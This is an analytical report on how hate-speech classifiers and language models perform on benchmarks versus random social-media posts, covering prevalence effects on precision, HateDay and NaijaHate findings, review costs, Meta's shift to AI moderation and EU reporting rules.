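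Newer models may score well because they handle negation and quotation better, but their scores may also partly reflect memorization. A benchmark is contaminated if a model's training text includes its cases and labels. HateCheck came out in 2020, and Röttger and colleagues released the multilingual version in 2022, before companies trained most of the models in these comparisons.

The dates make contamination possible, but results on other public datasets suggest that it does not guarantee a high score. Su and colleagues tested three models on HateCheck, their own new benchmark, and LatentHatred, a 2021 dataset of implicit hate from Twitter.

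| Accuracy | HateCheck | LatentHatred | SoftHateBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 95.1% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.6% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| gpt-oss | 92.8% | 76.6% | 55.1% |

Harder posts and less consistent labels explain the lower scores on datasets other than HateCheck more easily than memorisation does. The low scores on SoftHateBench, which was new, could mean that the models had seen HateCheck in training, but accuracy was also 14 to 18 points lower on LatentHatred than on HateCheck, even though LatentHatred had been public for years. Gemma's AUC was also low, at 0.605, on HateXplain, another dataset from 2021. HateCheck's short sentences may still be easier to memorise, and more copies of them may be online.

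Results in other languages are also weak evidence that models understand the test cases rather than memorising them. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a model, HIPPO, on English instructions and tested it on the multilingual suite. HIPPO did worst in Arabic and Hindi and better in Chinese, which the paper links to differences in script and in the amount of pretraining text. The test cases in all ten languages became public together, so memorisation alone would not produce this order unless copies of the Chinese cases were more common online.

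Newly written cases are better evidence because a model trained before they existed cannot have memorised them. OpenAI's o3 had F1 scores of 80 to 89 on the Southeast Asian tests that Ng and colleagues published in 2026, up to 29 points above the weakest model. Models without fine-tuning were inconsistent on a second set, which a language model wrote in a more colloquial style. Fine-tuning helped most with implicit hate and counter speech, but the models still did poorly on altered spelling and on hate spread over more than one clause.

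Better understanding therefore probably accounts for much of the progress on HateCheck, and contamination may add an unknown amount. To measure that amount, researchers could write new, equally difficult sentences for each of HateCheck's tests after a model's training ends and compare the model's scores on the original and new sentences, but none of these studies did so.

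## From test score to moderation on a real platform

None of the test sets discussed so far has the same proportion of hate as ordinary platform traffic, where hate is rare. That rarity alone can mean that most of the posts a good classifier flags are not hateful.

### How prevalence changes precision

Let p be the prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful. Let r be the classifier's recall and f its false positive rate, the share of harmless posts that it flags. Out of N posts, pN are hateful, and the classifier flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

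precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. The table shows its results on a million posts at different levels of hate-speech prevalence.

| Share hateful | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 400,000 | 10,000 | 97.6% |
| 31% (English research datasets taken together) | 248,000 | 13,800 | 94.7% |
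| 0.7% (average of the HateDay samples) | 5,600 | 19,860 | 22.0% |
| 0.16% (random Nigerian tweets) | 1,280 | 19,968 | 6.0% |

At a prevalence of 0.7%, the classifier still catches four fifths of the hate speech, but almost four out of five of its flags are wrong. The false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.56% for half of the flags to be right at the same recall.

The formula covers only the effect of prevalence, but in practice r and f change too, because a platform's harmless posts differ from those in a dataset. In the audit of commercial services, Perspective wrongly flagged a far larger share of the harmless posts in HateXplain, which were collected by searching for hateful terms, than of those in Civil Comments. Ordinary traffic has fewer of these difficult posts, so a classifier wrongly flags a smaller share of its harmless posts.

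### Random tweets from a single day

*HateDay* is the broadest test of public classifiers on ordinary traffic. It draws on every tweet posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, about 375 million tweets by 40 million users. The team removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English, 240,000 in total. After practising until their agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under detailed guidelines, and the majority decided the label.

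On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India, although the paper also reports 430 hateful Indian tweets, which would be 2.2%. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones.

For each sample, the team tested up to five of the most downloaded open-source classifiers, Perspective's identity-attack score, and two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. They also ran these systems on existing research datasets and on HateCheck. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

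The 9.4% is an average across every type of system, including some very weak ones. A platform would choose the best one available, and the best system for each sample averaged about 20% on the random tweets and 48% on the research datasets.

| Sample | Best system on random tweets | Research datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Perspective | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | Perspective | 58.9% | 10.1% |
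| French | Perspective | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | Open-source classifier | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Indonesian | Perspective | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | Perspective | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | Perspective | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| Turkish | Perspective | 31.4% | 6.5% |
| United States | Perspective | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| India | Perspective | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | Open-source classifier | 65.7% | 30.9% |
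| Kenya | Perspective | 31.6% | 9.1% |

The score hardly drops in French but falls by more than 80% in English and Indonesian. No system in any sample had both precision and recall above 50% at the same threshold. The highest F1 was 0.47, for India.

High scores on functional tests did not hold on real tweets. In each round of Vidgen and colleagues' project, annotators wrote posts to fool the current model. The RoBERTa model from the last round had an average precision of 98.7% on HateCheck, a functional test, but 4.2% on random English tweets.

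### Offensive tweets and unfamiliar targets

HateDay examined the 50 tweets that the best system for each sample ranked highest. On average, 32.3% of them were offensive but not hateful. In five samples, including English and the United States, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among the top-ranked tweets. Davidson and colleagues described this confusion between offensive and hateful language in 2017. It is a bigger problem in random traffic because offensive language is much more common there than hate.

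The team found that many of the neutral tweets with high scores quoted hate speech. One, for example, asked who had called Ukrainians subhuman. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the earlier message.

The team also examined the hateful tweets that the best system left out of its top 1%. Attacks on political groups were over-represented among these misses in 10 of the 12 samples, and attacks based on gender in 7. Tweets on which the annotators disagreed were over-represented too. In two thirds of the samples, political hate was more common among the random tweets than in research datasets, so the classifiers' training data probably contained too little of it.

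To test this explanation, the team measured how closely the targets covered by existing datasets matched the targets of hate in each sample. Average precision was higher where the match was closer (a correlation of 0.76), but it had no significant correlation with the amount of available training data. The finding is plausible, but it comes from 12 samples, and average precision also rises with the prevalence of hate. India had both the highest average precision and by far the most hate.

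Some of the political misses result from differing definitions of hate speech. HateDay counts "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but HateCheck's definition does not include political parties among the protected groups. About 66% of the hate in the German sample was political. A classifier that applied HateCheck's definition perfectly would therefore put only about a third of the German hate at the top of its ranking, and its average precision would be around 35%. The best German result was 19.3%, so definitions can't explain the whole shortfall, but a classifier trained on another definition could not realistically have reached 100%.

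### How much of the gap is arithmetic

A random ranking would score about 69% on HateCheck and 0.4% on HateDay's English tweets, because those are the shares of hateful posts in each. Dividing a classifier's score by this chance level gives the lift, which is one way to allow for the difference. These are the figures for Perspective in English.

| Test set | Share hateful | Average precision | Lift | Highest possible lift |
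|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 68.8% | 95.1% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Research datasets | About 31% | 58.9% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| HateDay | 0.4% | 10.1% | 25 | 250 |

(The HateDay paper gives Perspective's score on the English research datasets as 58.9% in one place and 52.9% in another. The lower figure would make the lift 1.7.)

The order reverses when performance is measured by lift, and Perspective does best on the random tweets. But lift is biased the other way, since even a perfect ranking of the HateCheck cases has a lift of only 1.5. A fairer comparison would hold the ability to separate hate from other posts constant and calculate the resulting score at each prevalence.

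The published average precision of a classifier isn't enough to work out how it would perform where hate is rarer. Two hypothetical classifiers could both have an average precision of about 59% on a dataset where 31% of posts are hateful. The first tends to give hateful posts higher scores, but the scores of hateful and other posts form overlapping bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. The second ranks 30% of the hateful posts above everything else and orders the remaining posts at random. If only 0.4% of posts were hateful and nothing else changed, the average precision would be about 2% for the first classifier and 30% for the second.

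Perspective's 10.1% lies between the two. If it works like the first classifier, it separated hateful posts from others better in random tweets than in research datasets, but if it works like the second, it did much worse. So neither the fall from 59% to 10% nor the overall fall from 40% to 9.4% shows that Perspective ranks real tweets less accurately. Researchers could test whether it does by randomly deleting hateful posts from the research datasets until only 0.4% of the remaining posts were hateful, then recalculating average precision.

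HateDay's practical conclusion holds despite this objection. A platform has to work at the real prevalence, where most of what these systems flag is not hateful, whatever the reason. But the arithmetic undermines the idea that the gap measures how badly classifiers generalise. It also affects comparisons between countries. Kenya's average precision of 9.1% is far below India's 42.9%, but its lift is about 59 and India's is about 25.

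### Other weaknesses of the comparison

The research datasets are an inconsistent standard for comparison. HateDay took its language-level collections from *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey that kept only datasets that fit a broad United Nations definition of hate speech, but the individual datasets still have their own definitions. The public version of the English collection, *English Hate Speech Superset*, merges 22 datasets and reduces every label to hateful or not. Some of these datasets cover only sexism or prejudice against East Asians, so a post attacking another group could count as not hateful.

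Some of the open-source classifiers had also been trained on posts in these collections. The English collection includes HateXplain and the posts by Vidgen and colleagues' annotators, and HateDay tested classifiers trained on each of those datasets. It tested them on a random tenth of each collection, which could include posts from their training data. This overlap may be why an Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on research datasets and 3.5% on random tweets. It would not affect the two language models in the same way, but they also scored far lower on the random tweets.

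HateDay also put the language models at a disadvantage. It asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful, without defining "hateful", and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so thousands of tweets tie, which hurts the models on average precision because that metric rewards a fine ranking. Both models were also small and date from 2024. The results are therefore weak evidence for HateDay's conclusion that trained classifiers beat prompted models, and they are of little use for judging current language models.

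Low prevalence also limits the precision of better models. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a model with a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 4%, roughly the level that the best models reached on HateCheck in 2026, would have a precision of only 14%. HateCheck's harmless cases are deliberately difficult, so the model's false positive rate on ordinary tweets would probably be lower, but measuring it would require a test on random posts.

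Even a sample of 20,000 tweets contains few hateful ones. The Kenyan sample had 31, so each one changes recall by about three percentage points, and the 95% interval around Perspective's score there runs from about 3% to 15%. The differences between languages are less certain than they look, though the difference between 9% and 87% is certainly real.

HateDay also acknowledges that its tweets come from one platform on one day, that its labels ignore images and video, and that the software used to detect languages and locations makes mistakes. Twitter may have removed some hateful tweets before they were collected, but probably few, because the tweets were only about ten minutes old. For moderation, the most important limitation is that the team could not test platforms' private models and data.

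### Nigerian tweets

*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with the same lead researcher, looked at Nigeria in more depth. It started with 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users who gave a location there. For training, the researchers labelled 1,607 tweets found by keyword and 2,405 found by active learning. For testing, they labelled 29,999 random tweets and another 1,965 that at least one of ten classifiers had scored as very likely to be hateful.

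Only 49 of the random tweets (0.16%) were hateful, and 46 of these (about 94%) contained none of the 134 hate-related words and group names the team had used for its keyword search. In the keyword sample, 7.5% of the hateful tweets contained none of these terms. The random sample is small, but it is strong evidence that a keyword search misses most of the hate on a platform, even when local sources supply the words.

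The table shows average precision for some of the systems. The held-out tweets come from the same keyword and active-learning samples as the training tweets.

| System | Held-out tweets | High-scored tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet, trained on NaijaHate | 83.6% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| NaijaXLM-T, trained on NaijaHate | 83.4% | 89.3% | 33.7% |
| Perspective | – | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | – | 60.3% | 3.1% |
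| XLM-T, trained on HateXplain | – | 51.8% | 0.6% |

Here too, part of the drop between columns comes from differences in the share of tweets that were hateful, which was about 28% for the held-out tweets and 50% for the high-scored ones. The two imaginary kinds of classifier, adjusted to score 83% on the held-out tweets, would score about 8% and 70% on the random ones. The actual result of 34% falls between these, so it doesn't show that the classifier was worse at separating hateful tweets from the rest in the random sample.

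Comparisons within the last column avoid the problem, because every system was tested on the same tweets. They show a large benefit from local data. NaijaXLM-T is a multilingual model that the team pretrained further on the 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets. BERTweet, which had no such pretraining, did just as well after training on the Nigerian labels, so the labels seem to matter more than the pretraining. The classifier trained on HateXplain gave very high scores to tweets with a Hausa greeting, because one word in the greeting is spelled like an American slur against Jews.

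HateDay offers a partial check with new tweets. On its Nigerian sample, an open-source classifier trained on the NaijaHate data had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. HateDay's guidelines drew partly on NaijaHate's, which gave that classifier an advantage.

### The cost of human review

With precision this low, a platform that removed every flagged post would mostly remove acceptable ones. The usual alternative is to have people read the flagged posts and decide. The cost then depends on the share of all posts that the classifier flags, which follows from the definitions of recall and precision:

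share to review = recall × prevalence / precision

HateDay estimates that moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. At an average prevalence of 0.7%, about one in 18 of the tweets they read would be hateful. Ten percent of a day's tweets is 19,300 for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. If a moderator spent half a minute on each tweet, an eight-hour shift would cover 960, so reading the English tweets would take about 5,300 moderators every day.

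Reading 10% of tweets would catch 70% to 90% of the hate in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. Reading 1% would catch only 20% to 40% in most samples. These estimates are slightly optimistic because the team used the same tweets to choose the best system for each sample.

Each further gain in recall requires reading more tweets than the last. In Nigeria, where people posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that reading the top 1% would catch 60% of the hateful tweets. That is 9,200 tweets a day, or work for about ten people at half a minute per tweet. Reading the top 10% would catch 76%, but only about 240 of the extra 82,800 tweets would be hateful, or one in 350. The estimate is rough because the increase from 60% to 76% is based on about eight tweets in the random sample.

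These calculations also assume that the reviewers are always right. HateDay's trained annotators disagreed on 6.6% of tweets, more than nine times the share that was hateful, although some of those disagreements must have been over whether a tweet was offensive or neutral. Review is also hard on moderators, who spend their days reading whatever the classifier ranks as most hateful.

### What platforms have that public classifiers lack

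Besides the text of a post, a platform has records of its author, the author's earlier posts and followers, and any message it answers. This information would help with some of HateDay's hardest cases, such as replies that make no sense on their own.

User reports can help even if the classifier stays the same, because they change the prevalence. Suppose 10% of reported posts are hateful. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, precision on reported posts is

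0.80 × 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) = 82%

compared with 22% on all posts. This is optimistic, since harmless posts that annoy people enough to be reported are probably harder to classify than average. It also does nothing about hate that nobody reports, for instance in a group whose members all approve of it.

Platforms also know how many people saw each post. If 10 out of 100 hateful posts get 90% of the views, a system that catches only those 10 early has a recall of 10% but prevents most of the exposure. HateDay suggests that views may also explain why two thirds of social media users in a UNESCO survey said they often encounter hate speech, although it makes up less than 1% of tweets. Recommendation algorithms may show hateful posts to more people, but even without them, someone who reads 200 random tweets a day would see one or two hateful ones at a prevalence of 0.7%.

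When a user appeals a removal and a moderator reverses it, the platform also gets a corrected label for a post that was hard for its system to classify. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta trained its moderation models partly on human decisions in appeals. However, appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals, and only those that users contest.

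HateDay therefore does not measure how well X, Facebook or TikTok moderates. Their systems may be much better than the public ones, but outsiders have to rely on what the companies disclose.

### What Meta discloses

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that in its latest tests its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules and found 10% more actual violations. This is the most specific claim published about those systems, and it comes from a company statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

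Both figures are relative, and neither has a baseline. Making 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators could mean that 8.7% of removals are wrong instead of 10%, or 43.5% instead of 50%. The comparison also covers violations in general, so the average could hide a much worse result for hate speech. San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* quotes the company as focusing its proactive enforcement on terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams, a list that does not include hate speech. Hate speech also depends more on context than a scam does.

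Figures on how much hate a company removes are just as hard to interpret. Suppose users post 100,000 hateful messages and the platform removes 4,000, of which its software found 3,800 before anyone reported them. The company can truthfully say that its software found 95% of the hate speech it removed, even though 96% of the hateful messages are still online. The 4% removal rate in this example is in line with a 2021 estimate, cited in NaijaHate, that Facebook removed only 3% to 5% of hate speech.

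Estimates from outside the platforms have problems too. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Such an increase could come from looser rules, worse enforcement or more hateful commenters, and the count depends on how the group identified hateful comments.

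### EU reporting rules

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on their moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms twice. These reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems, according to the European Commission's overview of the law. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). For the largest platforms, they covered July to December 2025.

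Accuracy can hide low precision. The classifier from the start of this section has an accuracy of 97.9% but a precision of 22%. The common format also has fields for precision and recall, by service and language, which are much more useful. But a platform can measure recall only by having people label a random sample of the posts it left online, and precision depends on who decides that a removal was wrong. Two platforms could report the same error rate but count errors differently. For example, a company that counted only successful appeals as errors would miss every wrongful removal that the user didn't appeal.

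### Disputed decisions

The DSA also lets users take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports figures from one such body, the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which reviewed more than 1,400 decisions on hate speech. In 70% of cases where a platform had left up content reported as hate speech, the centre thought the platform should have removed it. The share was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

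Platforms erred in the other direction as well. Across all topics, the centre disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed.

People dispute the decisions they think are wrong, so these figures are not error rates for moderation as a whole. Civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the hate-speech cases, and they presumably chose clear ones. The choice of cases could also explain the differences between platforms. The figures don't separate decisions made by software from those made by people. They do show that platforms left up many reported posts that an independent reviewer considered clear enough to remove.

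The centre could review the content in fewer than 3,000 of more than 10,000 decisions, because the platforms did not provide it for the others. Its rulings are not binding, and it knows of only a handful of hate-speech cases from civil society organisations in which the platform complied.

### The 2026 debate about automated moderation

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced more advanced AI systems for enforcing its rules and promised "fewer over-enforcement mistakes". It also planned to rely less on the outside firms that supply human moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, says that language models replaced about half of all requests for human review in 2025. Meta aims to replace more than 90% for some types of content.

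Employees describe the change very differently from the company. Harrison Dupré reports that some told the Guardian the systems misjudge nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rule. They also said that some teams had shrunk by half and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose 90% of decisions concern English posts and 10% concern posts in other languages, and that human moderators make 100 mistakes per 1,000 decisions in both. If the new system makes 80 in English and 150 in the other languages, its average is

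0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 150 = 87

which is 13% fewer than the human moderators make, although the other languages are 50% worse off. These numbers are invented, but HateDay found a gap of this kind in public systems. The best ones averaged 23.1% in European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Separate figures for each language and type of violation would show whether Meta's systems have one too.

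The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists possible benefits of using LLMs in moderation in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), such as fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users and less exposure of moderators to disturbing posts. The board expects improvements in languages with little training data, where Meta's employees report the most trouble. Its concerns include bias, invented facts, the handling of sarcasm and coded language, and how the systems will behave in a crisis. The board has had confidential access to Meta's system and is collecting comments on how to test and audit such systems before it publishes guidance for the whole industry.

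Some of the problems critics raise are older than language models. In a comment to the board, the organisation CyberWell (2026) points to inconsistent enforcement against accounts that have a large reach and repeatedly spread hate. A better classifier would not fix that if the platform already knows about the accounts. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) recall that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was already calling for transparency in automated moderation in 2020, when platforms expanded its use during the pandemic.

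Independent testers will soon lose their most useful public system, Perspective, which performed best in 10 of HateDay's 12 samples. It was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will close it at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped handling access requests after February and offers no direct help with moving to another service.
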